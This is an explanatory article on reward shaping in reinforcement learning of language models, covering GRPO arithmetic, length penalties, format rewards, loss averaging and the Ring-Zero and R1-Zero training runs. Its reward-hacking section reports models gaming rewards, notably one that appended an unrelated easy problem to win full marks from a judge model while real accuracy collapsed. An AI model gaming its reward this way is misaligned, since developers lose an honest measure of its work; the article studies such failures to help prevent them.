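# Reward shaping for format and efficiency in the reinforcement learning of language models, and its effects on response length

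## How reinforcement learning trains a language model, and what a shaping term changes

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to a high reward. Developers of large language models apply it late in training, once a model can write fluent text, and use it heavily for problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The simplest reward for these problems is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Many developers add to this reward, for example with a small bonus when the model puts its answer inside the required tags, or a penalty for every thousand words or each web search. Researchers call this practice reward shaping, and each addition a shaping term.

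None of these additions measures whether the answer is right, but training pushes up the total reward, which includes them. A given term's effect on the model, particularly on how much it writes and checks its own work, depends on fairly simple arithmetic.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training changes this rule, which is called the policy. To answer a question, the model draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until it produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. One complete answer produced this way is a rollout. On a hard question, most of the rollout is chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before its final answer. The outcome reward is the part of the score that depends only on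 whether the final answer is right.

In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe this process in the standard terms of reinforcement learning. The state is the question plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old state plus that token. The reward is normally zero at every token except the last.

### One training step

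Many developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO is a form of an older algorithm that needs a second network, about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an answer should score. GRPO drops that network and compares answers with one another instead, which reduces the computing resources needed for training.

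In each step, the training program samples a group of rollouts from the current policy for each question. A checker scores each rollout, for instance by comparing its final number with the known solution. The program converts the scores into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each rollout did than the group. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question. Rollouts could be up to 32,768 tokens long at first, and later up to twice that.

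The advantage of rollout i in a group of G is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Take four rollouts, two right and two wrong. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0 and the mean is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is 0.5 as well, and the right answers get +1 while the wrong ones get −1. (Software that divides the squared deviations by G − 1 rather than G would give ±0.87, which changes the scale and nothing else.)

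GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token in a rollout, so training reinforces an unnecessary paragraph in a correct answer as strongly as the line that solved the problem. To limit how far the model moves, GRPO clips the benefit of changing a token's probability in a single update and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. The original formula also averages the objective over the tokens in each answer, which itself affects response length.

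Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated how strongly an update moves the model toward its right answers and away from its wrong ones when rewards can only be 0 or 1. If k of G answers are right, the update has a multiplier equal to the standard deviation of the rewards, √(k(G − k))/G. With four answers, the multiplier reaches its maximum of 0.5 when two are right. It is zero when all four are right or all four are wrong, because every reward then equals the mean, and the question contributes nothing to training.

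Now suppose the developer subtracts 0.1 from a correct answer's reward for every 1,000 tokens. Making a term depend on a condition, here correctness, is called gating. One of the correct answers is 1,000 tokens long and the other 3,000, so their rewards fall to 0.9 and 0.7. The mean reward is now 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.406.

| Answer | Length in tokens | Outcome reward | Advantage | Reward after length charge | Advantage after length charge |
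|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 1,000 | 1 | +1 | 0.9 | +1.23 |
| Right, long | 3,000 | 1 | +1 | 0.7 | +0.74 |
| Wrong | any | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.98 |
| Wrong | any | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.98 |

Training still favours right answers over wrong ones, but it now reinforces the short right answer two-thirds more strongly than the long one. It does so whether the model solved the problem efficiently or skipped a check and happened to be right.

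The length penalty matters most when every answer in a group gets the same outcome reward. If all four answers are correct, their rewards differ only because of length, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies that difference however small the penalty is. Bay and Yearick estimated that 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all wrong, based on recorded solve rates for the 215,608 problems in the Big-Math collection.

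### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Added rewards caused problems in reinforcement learning before language models existed. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give a small example of the same mistake, in which each move has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. If each move toward the goal also earns a reward of 3, a step forward followed by a step back gives −1 + 3 − 1 = +1, so an agent that moves back and forth for long enough collects more total reward than one that reaches the goal.

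Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper that Klassen's slides present, found a kind of added reward that cannot do this. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential. It can be any guess at how promising the state is, even a bad one. Then, for each move from a state s to a state s′, pay the difference

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ, the discount factor, is the weight of a reward that arrives one step later. Language-model training almost always sets it to 1. In Klassen's example, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the road give +3 for a move forward and −3 for a move back, so the total reward for a round trip is −2, as it was without shaping.

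The general argument takes one line. Write the states of a rollout as s_0 (the question alone), s_1, and so on up to s_T (the finished answer). With γ = 1 the added rewards sum to

[Φ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + [Φ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

When the shaping terms are summed over an answer, every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel. If all finished answers have potential zero, the sum is −Φ(s_0), which depends only on the question. Every possible answer to that question then gains or loses the same amount, so whichever policy was best before is still best. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives zero potential at the end as the only requirement on Φ when episodes have a finite length.

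In plain GRPO, a potential-based term summed into the final score would have no effect, because adding the same constant to every reward in a group raises the mean by that constant and leaves the advantages unchanged. The term can help only if the training method gives credit to individual tokens or steps as they occur. *Length Value Model* (2026) describes such a use, with a learned model of response length as the potential. Individual tokens get a signal about length, but an answer earns nothing extra for being short. That paper limits the guarantee to a potential that stays fixed during training, whereas *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* extends it to potentials that change. The two are compatible because the sum still telescopes as long as the value added on entering a state is the value subtracted on leaving it.

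Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward may lead to a worse policy unless one assumes something more about the problem. A particular term can still be harmless in a particular problem, but the developer has no general guarantee of that and has to find out what the term does. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions against reading the converse as a rule that all useful shaping must be potential-based, and it covers methods for converting other bonuses into a form that preserves the optimum.

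### Why format rewards, length penalties and action bonuses do not cancel

A length penalty cannot be written as a potential. If the potential Φ starts at 0 and falls by 0.1 for every 1,000 tokens, it is −0.1 after 1,000 tokens and −0.3 after 3,000. The potential of a finished answer must be zero, so the last token adds back 0.1 for the short answer and 0.3 for the long one, and the total penalty is zero for both. A length penalty shortens answers only because nothing is added back at the end. A format reward cannot be written as a potential either, because it gives finished text with tags a higher reward than finished text without them, and a potential that ends at zero for both cannot do that.

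A length penalty can therefore change which policy is best. Suppose that, under the penalty above, one policy writes 1,000 tokens per answer and gets 80% of questions right. Its average reward is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A second policy writes 3,000 tokens per answer and gets every question right, but its average reward is 0.70. Training that finds the highest reward will produce the first policy, although it is less accurate. At 10,000 tokens, well within the limit that DeepSeek allowed R1-Zero, a correct answer would earn no more than a wrong one.

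Discounting also makes shorter correct answers worth more, without an explicit length penalty. Yang and colleagues point out that a discount factor γ below 1 shrinks the final reward more the later it comes. With γ = 0.9999, a correct answer would be worth about 0.90 after 1,000 tokens and 0.74 after 3,000, close to the schedule in the worked example.

Developers sometimes knowingly add a shaping term that lowers performance. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with an equally weighted sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward for enclosing the reasoning in tags. The model mixed English and Chinese in its chain of thought. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek added a term equal to the share of words in the target language. *DeepSeek-R1* reports slightly worse performance with that term in comparison runs, but the company kept it because people found the text easier to read.

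Developers can also reward particular actions when they train agents, which are models that work through a task in several steps with tools. Yi and Song (2026), in *HARNESSMDP*, studied the harness, the program around a language model that decides whether the next step should be to retrieve a document, call a tool, check, revise or submit. They proved that in this setting a potential-based term shifts every policy's expected score by the same constant, but a bonus for an action pattern can change which policy is best. They proved the second result with an example of a single decision, in which SUBMIT leads to a good result with a reward of 1 and CHECK leads to a bad result with a reward of 0. If CHECK earns a bonus larger than 1, the best policy is to choose CHECK, even though it leads to the bad result.

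In this crude example, checking ruins the task and the bonus exceeds the entire outcome reward. The proposition is only that such cases exist, but the same reasoning applies to small bonuses. A bonus of 0.1 reverses any choice in which the action it rewards lowers the chance of success by less than ten percentage points. If the agent can repeat the action and collect the bonus again, the bonuses add up. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) distinguishes one-time milestone bonuses, which cannot add up but can still change which course of action scores best, from bonuses at every step, which can favour longer runs and late finishes.

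Yi and Song instead rewarded only the end result and tested whether checking would emerge without a direct reward. Their controller learned from recorded runs, with more weight on runs that had beaten others at the same task. Across six kinds of task, episodes with a check before submission rose from 1 to 113 out of 1,080. Accuracy rose by 18.2 percentage points on a set of retail-service tasks, 13.2 on database tasks and 10.0 on coding. In the other five settings, it changed by less than 3 points in either direction. Forcing a check before every submission changed accuracy by only −2.3 to +0.3 points.

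That comparison is useful because it suggests that a check's value depends on when the agent makes it, which a flat bonus for checking ignores. The evidence is limited in places. Each setting had only 20 held-out tasks, and the same scoring procedure supplied both the training reward and the test result. The coding score gave credit for testing and checking, so the coding gain is partly a gain in the behaviour under study. Training without the bonus still had side effects, as the rate of premature submission on research tasks rose by 25 points.

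### Reward hacking, response length and deliberation depth

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward in a way the reward's designers did not intend. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define it more strictly, requiring that the thing the designers cared about also gets worse. They count padding and formatting tricks among the most common forms. A model that collects a format reward by writing an empty pair of reasoning tags is reward hacking, but one that writes shorter responses under a length penalty is not, since its developers asked for shorter text.

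Yang and colleagues argue that every shaping term gives the policy something else to exploit, and that a bare right-or-wrong reward is harder to hack because it is simpler. But it can still be hacked, because, as Wang and colleagues observe, a checker that tests only the final answer gives the same score to a sound derivation and to a correct guess with invented reasoning.

It is often impossible to tell from token counts whether a shaping term has done harm, because length and deliberation depth don't always increase together. Deliberation depth is how much checking, backtracking and searching a model does before it commits to an answer. Suppose the question is 17 × 24. One model writes 340 + 68 = 408, divides 408 by 24, gets 17 and stops. Another uses 300 tokens to restate the question and explain how multiplication works, then gives the same sum without checking it, so its response is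 several times longer but contains less deliberation.

In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) sampled 25 answers per question from eight variants of reasoning models on four mathematics and science tests. Longer answers tended to be less accurate, with an average correlation of −0.59 between length and accuracy. As an alternative to length, they measured how late the network settles on each token. The network computes a token through a stack of layers, and each layer has a provisional prediction. Their deep-thinking ratio is the share of tokens whose prediction settles only in roughly the last 15% of layers. It correlated with accuracy at +0.69 on average, though for one model on one test the figure was −0.66. These correlations are between averages over five bins of answers, which tend to look stronger than correlations between single answers. The ratio also measures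 effort inside the network, which is not quite the same as checking written out in the response.

Models write more on attempts that are going badly, so the negative figure for length does not show that writing more makes answers worse, either. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, controlled for this by drawing many answers to the same question from each of 25 models, then pairing a shorter answer with one at least 1.5 times as long that followed the same plan. On MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, the longer answers from 13 independently trained reasoning models were half a percentage point less accurate, or about the same. For five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its answers), the longer answers were 1.9 points more accurate.

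Wang and Reid then had language models label the surplus text without telling them which answer in each pair was right. Restating and elaborating never distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but verifying did, in both the DeepSeek-distilled models and the independent ones. If the same holds during training, a model could write much shorter responses without losing accuracy, as long as it kept the checks. However, a penalty based on token count penalizes tokens spent on checks as heavily as those spent on restatements.

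## A reward for correct tags, and answers that keep growing: Ring-Zero

DeepSeek neither rewarded nor penalized length when it trained R1-Zero, yet the model's answers grew longer throughout the run. The company started from a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and gave it no worked solutions to imitate. It used a fixed prompt to instruct the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. The model's score on AIME 2024, a competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *DeepSeek-R1* also reports that the model came to reconsider earlier steps more often, and that the word "wait" suddenly became common at one point in training. Length and accuracy both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of a rollout.

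In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) were less sure than many researchers that the growth was a sign of the model learning to reason. They found that R1-Zero's base model already wrote "wait" and "aha" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero wrote such self-corrections more often, but they did not necessarily come with higher accuracy.

The format reward that DeepSeek gave for using the tags can't explain much of the growth either. Once every rollout in a group uses the tags, they all get the same format reward, so it doesn't affect their advantages. It matters mainly early in training, while the model still gets the layout wrong.

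A strict format rule can harm training at that stage. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models on about 8,000 mathematics problems each. Their main runs rewarded only correct answers. For comparison, they trained two of the models with a reward of −1 for any response that did not put its final answer in a required box. Llama-3.1-8B, which is weak at following instructions, soon wrote much longer responses without becoming more accurate, and its training collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B used the box from the start, but later in training it lost accuracy and its chain of thought became much shorter.

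The arithmetic of a single group explains the first failure. Suppose one of four answers is right but unboxed, one is wrong but boxed, and two are wrong and unboxed. If the boxed wrong answer keeps its reward of 0, the rewards are −1, 0, −1 and −1. The boxed wrong answer then gets an advantage of +1.73, while the right answer gets −0.58, the same as the two wrong, unboxed answers. This doesn't explain what happened to Qwen-2.5-7B, which had no trouble boxing its answers, and Zeng and colleagues do not give a separate explanation.

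Nine of the ten models in the main runs wrote longer responses after training, but the added text differed greatly between models. In Mistral-Small-24B, behaviours such as verification and backtracking rose from almost no responses to about 50% of them, so deliberation depth rose with length. These behaviours hardly changed in Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen-2.5-32B, which had shown them from the start. Mistral-7B often hit the length limit, and Zeng and colleagues found incoherent text in a mixture of languages in its responses.

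### Two format rules in Ring-Zero

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, applied the R1-Zero recipe to a base model with a trillion parameters. Their reward for rollout i was

r_i = r_acc,i + r_format,i

where each part is 0 or 1. A fixed rule checked the answers at first. The later problems had answers that could take several valid forms, so the researchers had another language model compare each response with the reference answer. They could not afford to test every design choice at full size, and ran their comparisons on a related model with 104 billion parameters.

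Tang and colleagues compared two versions of the format rule. The loose version required a pair of reasoning tags and accepted anything after them. The strict version required the reasoning in one pair of tags, the answer in a second pair, and then the end marker. Under the loose rule, responses quickly became longer while the reward did not change. When the researchers read the raw text, they found that the model gave its answer and then kept writing garbled text without stopping. The strict rule prevented this, and they used it in every stage of training.

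The garbled text did not raise the reward, as reward hacking must, so Tang and colleagues overstate slightly when they say that the model was exploiting the loose format. The loose rule did not penalize text after the answer. A response that stopped promptly earned the same reward as one that continued for thousands of tokens, so the reward did not train the model when to stop.

*ScalePRM* (2025) describes a case in which text after the answer did increase the reward, which came from a language model that read the whole response. When the researchers removed the rule against further text, the model being trained attempted the given problem, then added an unrelated problem that it could solve, and received full marks. With two of the three kinds of reward model, the training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 steps, while accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero. Since Ring-Zero's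 later training also used a language model as a judge, the strict rule may have protected it from this exploit as well.

But the strict rule probably contributed to another unwanted behaviour. Tang and colleagues noticed that near what seemed to be its token limit, the model would break off its reasoning and guess, which they call "context anxiety". In their example, the question is how many triangles appear in a 10 × 10 grid with one diagonal drawn in. The model mentions the time it has already invested, announces an educated guess and answers 20. (The answer is 110, because any of the 11 horizontal lines encloses one triangle with the diagonal and each of 10 vertical lines.)

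Tang and colleagues explain that an unfinished response earns nothing, while a guess might be right. Their reward strengthens this incentive to guess, because a finished response earns the format point even when its answer is wrong. If 15 of 16 rollouts on a hard question run out of room and earn 0, and one stops early with a wrong guess in the correct layout and earns 1, the wrong guess gets an advantage of +3.87. With a reward for correctness alone, all 16 rollouts would have scored 0 and the group would have had no effect. They do not report how often the model guessed in this way.

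### Longer answers to questions already solved

With the strict rule in place, the model stopped once it had answered, but its reasoning kept getting longer. Tang and colleagues call this "length inertia" and offer two pieces of evidence. First, responses to simple questions that the model answered correctly on its first attempt grew longer during training, although the model didn't need extra reasoning to get them right.

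Tang and colleagues also compared training runs with limits of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. Average responses were nearly twice as long under the higher limit, but the reward was only marginally higher. They conclude that the model uses however many tokens it is allowed, regardless of a problem's difficulty. They estimate that 67.6% of mathematics problems need no more than 4,000 tokens, so the higher limit should not help on most questions.

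The second comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. Average length can double because responses to hard questions get much longer while responses to easy ones stay the same, and a higher limit also lets long attempts finish that a lower one would have cut off. The first comparison looks directly at easy questions, but it has another problem if the researchers selected the solved questions afresh from each batch, as their description suggests. A better model solves harder questions on the first attempt, and those take longer to answer, so the average could rise without any single question getting a longer response. Following a fixed set of easy questions through training would show whether responses to the same questions get longer.

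The results also may not fully extend to the larger model. Tang and colleagues needed a hand-designed reward to get the 104-billion-parameter model to structure and check its reasoning, but the trillion-parameter model learned to do both without one.

### How averaging the loss affects length

Tang and colleagues attribute length inertia to the way they combined tokens into an update. Rollouts have different lengths, and developers commonly combine their tokens in one of two ways. Per-response averaging, as in the original GRPO formula, takes the average within each response and then the average over responses. Per-token averaging pools all the tokens in the group and takes a single average. If response i has advantage A_i and T_i tokens, and the group has G responses, the weight on each of its tokens is

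- per-response averaging: A_i / (G × T_i)
- per-token averaging: A_i / (T_1 + … + T_G)

For example, a group might have two right answers of 450 tokens each and two wrong answers, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, for a total of 2,000 tokens. Each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1.

| Wrong answer | Per-response: push on each token | Per-response: total push | Per-token: push on each token | Per-token: total push |
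|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | −0.0025 | −0.25 | −0.0005 | −0.05 |
| 1,000 tokens | −0.00025 | −0.25 | −0.0005 | −0.50 |

Per-response averaging gives the two wrong answers equal total weight, so each token in the short answer gets ten times the weight of each token in the long one. Per-token averaging weights every token equally, so the long answer gets ten times the total weight of the short one.

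Researchers have found a bias toward length in both per-response and per-token averaging. Liu and colleagues point out that under per-response averaging, each token of a long wrong answer gets very little punishment, so training favors long wrong answers over short ones. Among right answers it favors short ones, whose tokens get the most reinforcement. Tang and colleagues argue that under per-token averaging, a long right answer accumulates more total reinforcement than a short one. But a long wrong answer also accumulates more punishment, so their argument doesn't establish whether answers will get longer or shorter.

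Suppose, as a simplification, that training can change only the probability p that the model stops after any given token. In an answer of T tokens, the model stopped once and continued T − 1 times. Making this answer more likely therefore raises p because of the last token and lowers it because of all the others. The net effect on the log-odds of p is 1 − pT, which is positive for answers shorter than the average length of 1/p and negative for longer ones.

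The average length in the example is 500 tokens, so p = 1/500. Multiplied by the advantages, the contributions are −0.8 from the short wrong answer, +1.0 from the long wrong answer and +0.1 from each right answer. Per-token averaging gives all four the same weight. They sum to +0.4, so the model becomes more likely to stop and its answers get shorter. Per-response averaging divides each contribution by the length of its answer, which leaves −0.0080 from the short wrong answer, +0.0010 from the long wrong one and +0.0002 from each right answer, or about −0.0066 in total. The model then becomes less likely to stop and its answers get longer, which is the bias that Liu and colleagues describe.

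If the lengths are swapped instead, so that the right answers have 100 and 1,000 tokens and the wrong ones have 450 each, every sign flips, and per-token rather than per-response averaging makes answers longer. In general, per-token averaging lengthens answers in this model if the right answers are longer on average than the wrong ones. Under per-response averaging, the shortest answers dominate, so length increases if those are mostly wrong.

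When a real model stops depends on what it has written, so the calculation can at best predict a direction. In *Balanced Aggregation*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result for the full GRPO update. They showed that per-token averaging weights the right answers by their average length and the wrong answers by theirs, so whichever are longer on average have more influence.

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, object that Liu and colleagues consider only the division by length and overlook that a longer response has more tokens to add up. The table supports this objection, since the total under per-response averaging is −0.25 at either length. Fatemi and colleagues still expect wrong answers to make responses longer because a negative advantage makes the end marker less likely, but their proof covers only the end marker.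 In the simplified model, the other 999 tokens of the long wrong answer push toward stopping, and their combined effect outweighs that of the end marker.

Fatemi and colleagues also showed that responses can grow longer even when longer responses earn no more reward than shorter ones. They used PPO, the older algorithm on which GRPO is based, to train a small model on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Every response received a reward of −0.5, and the loss kept falling as responses grew longer. GRPO would not behave this way here, because identical rewards produce advantages of zero.

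### How far Dr. GRPO and Ring-Zero agree

Liu and colleagues proposed a fix called Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". It divides by a constant, such as the maximum length, instead of by each response's own length. It also omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, a step that gives relatively more weight to questions that nearly all or nearly none of the rollouts get right. They tested it on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, with mathematics problems and a reward for correct answers only. Under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO, responses grew longer while the reward was rising. When the reward began to level off, responses kept growing under GRPO, but Dr. GRPO limited the growth. Wrong answers on the test problems were also much shorter with Dr. GRPO.

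Dividing by a constant changes only the scale of an update, so Dr. GRPO treats length the same way as the first stage of Ring-Zero, in which Tang and colleagues added up all the tokens without dividing by response length. Liu and colleagues stopped the growth in length by removing that division, but Tang and colleagues hold the same change responsible for the growth. When Tang and colleagues compared the two kinds of averaging on the 104-billion-parameter model, per-token averaging made the chain of thought much longer, while per-response averaging kept its length flat.

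The two groups agree about the weight on each token, and neither accepts longer responses as proof of better reasoning. Both saw responses get longer while the model was still improving when the sum was not divided by response length. Their results conflict when training does divide by length, as responses kept growing in one experiment but not in the other.

The conflict could be explained by whether the longer answers tended to be right or wrong. Fatemi and colleagues compared right and wrong answers from four models on three tests, and the wrong answers were longer on average in every case. For one small Qwen mathematics model, wrong answers on MATH-500 averaged 815 tokens and right answers 477. When wrong answers are longer, per-token averaging should restrain length, as it did for Liu and colleagues. Ring-Zero began with a base model that wrote short responses under a limit of 4,000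 tokens, and its longer attempts may have succeeded more often. This is only a guess, because Tang and colleagues do not give separate lengths for right and wrong answers. The experiments also differed in model size, the clipping rule and whether the advantages were divided by the standard deviation.

*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that the training questions affect response length. Liu, Yin and colleagues used GSPO, a variant of GRPO that also divides by response length but clips whole responses instead of single tokens. When they trained a model for images and text on one set of questions, its responses became much shorter. When they added harder mathematics problems, the responses grew with the same formula. Removing the division by length made them grow considerably faster, which fits the Ring-Zero result. They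 think the bias in GRPO itself is small, because right and wrong answers roughly balance.

Like Ring-Zero, two other sets of experiments link per-token averaging to longer responses. Zeng and colleagues used it in the runs that lengthened responses in nine of ten models. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found consistently longer responses with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that uses per-token averaging, but no reliable gain in accuracy from the extra length. The paper suggests that the model writes more to collect more rewards along the way, which can't be right if the reward comes only at the end. DAPO also changes several other parts of GRPO, so averaging may not account for the whole difference in length.

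*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends Dr. GRPO to developers whose models write longer and longer responses without becoming more accurate. This advice looks too simple, because a developer with a run like Ring-Zero's first stage would already be using Dr. GRPO's treatment of length. Comparing the lengths of right and wrong answers first would be more useful.

Neither kind of averaging gives better accuracy in general. Huang and colleagues trained two models on each of two sets of problems. At the end of training, per-response averaging was ahead in three of the four cases, by 0.8 to 2.7 percentage points, and per-token averaging was ahead by 1.2 points in the other. They also tried averaging the tokens of right and wrong answers separately, so that the length of one group doesn't affect the other. This method had the highest final accuracy in three of the four cases. *Tricks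 or Traps?* (2025) found that per-token averaging worked better for base models and per-response averaging for models that had already had further training.

### Shorter answers and three length tiers

Tang and colleagues used the two kinds of averaging in the same order. They used per-token averaging in the first stage because the base model gave short responses and they wanted it to start reasoning at length. They doubled the token limit every 800 steps, from 4,000 up to 64,000. By the end, the responses contained a lot of repetition and circular reasoning. Training also became unstable, because small numerical differences between the software that sampled responses and the software that updated the model grew with response length.

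The researchers then had the trained model answer each question several times and kept the shortest correct response. They asked the model to find redundant passages in that response, deleted them, and trained the original base model on the shortened responses, a form of self-distillation. In the second stage of reinforcement learning, they switched to per-response averaging to keep responses from growing longer again. They also dropped the penalty for drifting from a reference model.

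The model's accuracy on AIME 2026 rose from 84.2% after the first stage to 88.1% after distillation and 92.5% after the second stage. Tang and colleagues also compared it with four other models on AIME problems that all five had solved. The model used 6,368 tokens per problem on average, less than half as many as any of the other four.

Selecting the shortest correct response risks favoring lucky guesses, which are usually shorter than careful derivations. Tang and colleagues also say they removed repeated verification, and verification was the only kind of surplus text that distinguished right answers from wrong ones in Wang and Reid's experiments. The rising scores suggest that the model lost nothing it needed for these tests. But Tang and colleagues do not report how often it checked its work before and after, and further reinforcement learning could have restored some of the checks. They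 describe the procedure as a heuristic workaround and would prefer a single objective that covers both accuracy and length.

In the third stage they sorted the questions into three tiers of difficulty. Each tier had its own instruction at the start of the prompt and its own token limit, and the program cut off any response that reached the limit. Users can choose a tier by giving the model that tier's instruction. The table shows some of the results. HMMT is a tournament run by students at Harvard and MIT, IMOAnswerBench contains olympiad problems, and the last column is the unweighted average over all seven tests that Tang and colleagues used.

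| Tier | Token limit | Average tokens used | AIME 2026 | HMMT Feb. 2026 | IMOAnswerBench | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4,000 | 2,353 | 68.8% | 52.5% | 54.1% | 64.0% |
| Medium | 16,000 | 8,085 | 90.8% | 74.1% | 70.8% | 82.8% |
| High | 64,000 (128,000 for these results) | 20,817 | 91.4% | 78.4% | 72.7% | 85.6% |

The medium tier uses about 3.4 times as many tokens as the low tier and scores 19 percentage points higher on average. The high tier uses 2.6 times as many tokens as the medium tier and adds less than 3 points. About 70% of the high tier's gain comes from the HMMT tests and IMOAnswerBench, and on AIME 2026 the gain is only 0.6 points.

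Adding the tiers lowered accuracy. With the same extended limit, the model from the second stage averaged 88.2% on the seven tests, 2.6 points more than the high tier. Tang and colleagues attribute the gap partly to a shortage of good training examples with very long reasoning, and partly to interference from the low and medium tiers, which trained the same model to finish much sooner.

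## Training on format and length with no correct answers

Ring-Zero combined a format reward with a reward for correct answers. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, rewarded models only for format and length. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that Alibaba had trained on a large amount of mathematics. Its average score on three mathematics tests rose from 36.6% to 56.8%, while a copy trained on correct answers reached 53.0%.

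Xin and colleagues conclude that format and length can replace correct answers as a reward signal, because reinforcement learning mostly brings out mathematical ability that the model already has. However, Qwen models also improve when the rewards are random, so a rising score on Qwen is weak evidence that a reward tracks correctness.

### The two rewards

Xin and colleagues trained on either DeepScaleR, a collection of 17,000 competition problems, or the 7,500 training problems of MATH. They used GRPO with eight rollouts per question and a limit of 3,072 tokens.

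The format reward R_f is 1 if the response has a box containing valid mathematical notation, and 0 otherwise. An empty box earns nothing, but a well-formed wrong answer earns the full point. The length reward R_l depends on x, the response's length as a share of the maximum, and on a turning point p, normally 0.5:

- if x ≤ p: R_l = 1 − (1 − x/p)²
- if x > p: R_l = 1 − 2((x − p)/(1 − p))²

A response with a valid box earns R_f + R_l. A response without one earns the lower of R_l and 0, so a good length cannot make up for a missing box. If the maximum is the 3,072-token limit, the rewards are as follows.

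| Length in tokens | Length reward | Total with a valid box | Total without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 307 | 0.36 | 1.36 | 0 |
| 768 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 0 |
| 1,536 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2,304 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3,072 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The length reward is at least half its maximum for responses of about 450 to 2,300 tokens. A wrong answer boxed after 1,536 tokens earns 2, while a right answer boxed after 200 tokens earns 1.24.

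### What format and length each added

More than 85% of the total improvement came within about the first 15 steps, when the model trained on format alone kept pace with the one trained on correct answers. The format-only model had barely improved further by step 100. The table gives average scores on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and AMC 2023 (another American competition) after training on DeepScaleR.

| Model | Before training | Correct answers | Format only | Format and length |
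|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1% | 43.1% | 41.0% | 43.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6% | 53.0% | 51.6% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2% | 64.5% | 62.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (OctoThinker version) | 18.7% | 38.7% | 30.4% | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3% | 13.1% | 13.2% | 13.7% |
| Mistral-7B (Mathstral version) | 23.6% | 32.9% | 27.7% | 31.8% |

Training on format alone produced 91% of the gain from training on correct answers for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 58% for the Llama model and 44% for the Mistral model. Xin and colleagues report that training on format and length together reaches over 90% of the performance of correct-answer training on every model, but that ratio includes the score each model had before training. Format and length together produced 78% of the gain for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, 85% for Llama and 88% for Mistral.

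The plateau is expected because GRPO compares rewards within a group of responses. In one of the paper's tests, 96.3% of responses had a valid format after format-only training. At that rate, if failures are independent, about 74% of groups of eight contain no failures. Every response in such a group gets the same format reward, so the group has no effect on training unless the length reward breaks the tie.

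Responses became shorter over the first 30 steps under all three rewards. They then grew by 14% under the length reward and stayed short under the other two.

The length reward's benefit is clearest outside the Qwen family. Adding it to the format reward raised the Mistral model's score on MATH-500 from 52.0% to 62.8%. The evidence is weaker on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Xin and colleagues also tried replacing the reward's curve with two straight lines that had the same peak and end points. This version averaged 51.0%, and they conclude that the exact curve doesn't matter. But the format reward alone averaged 51.6%, so the change removed the length reward's entire benefit.

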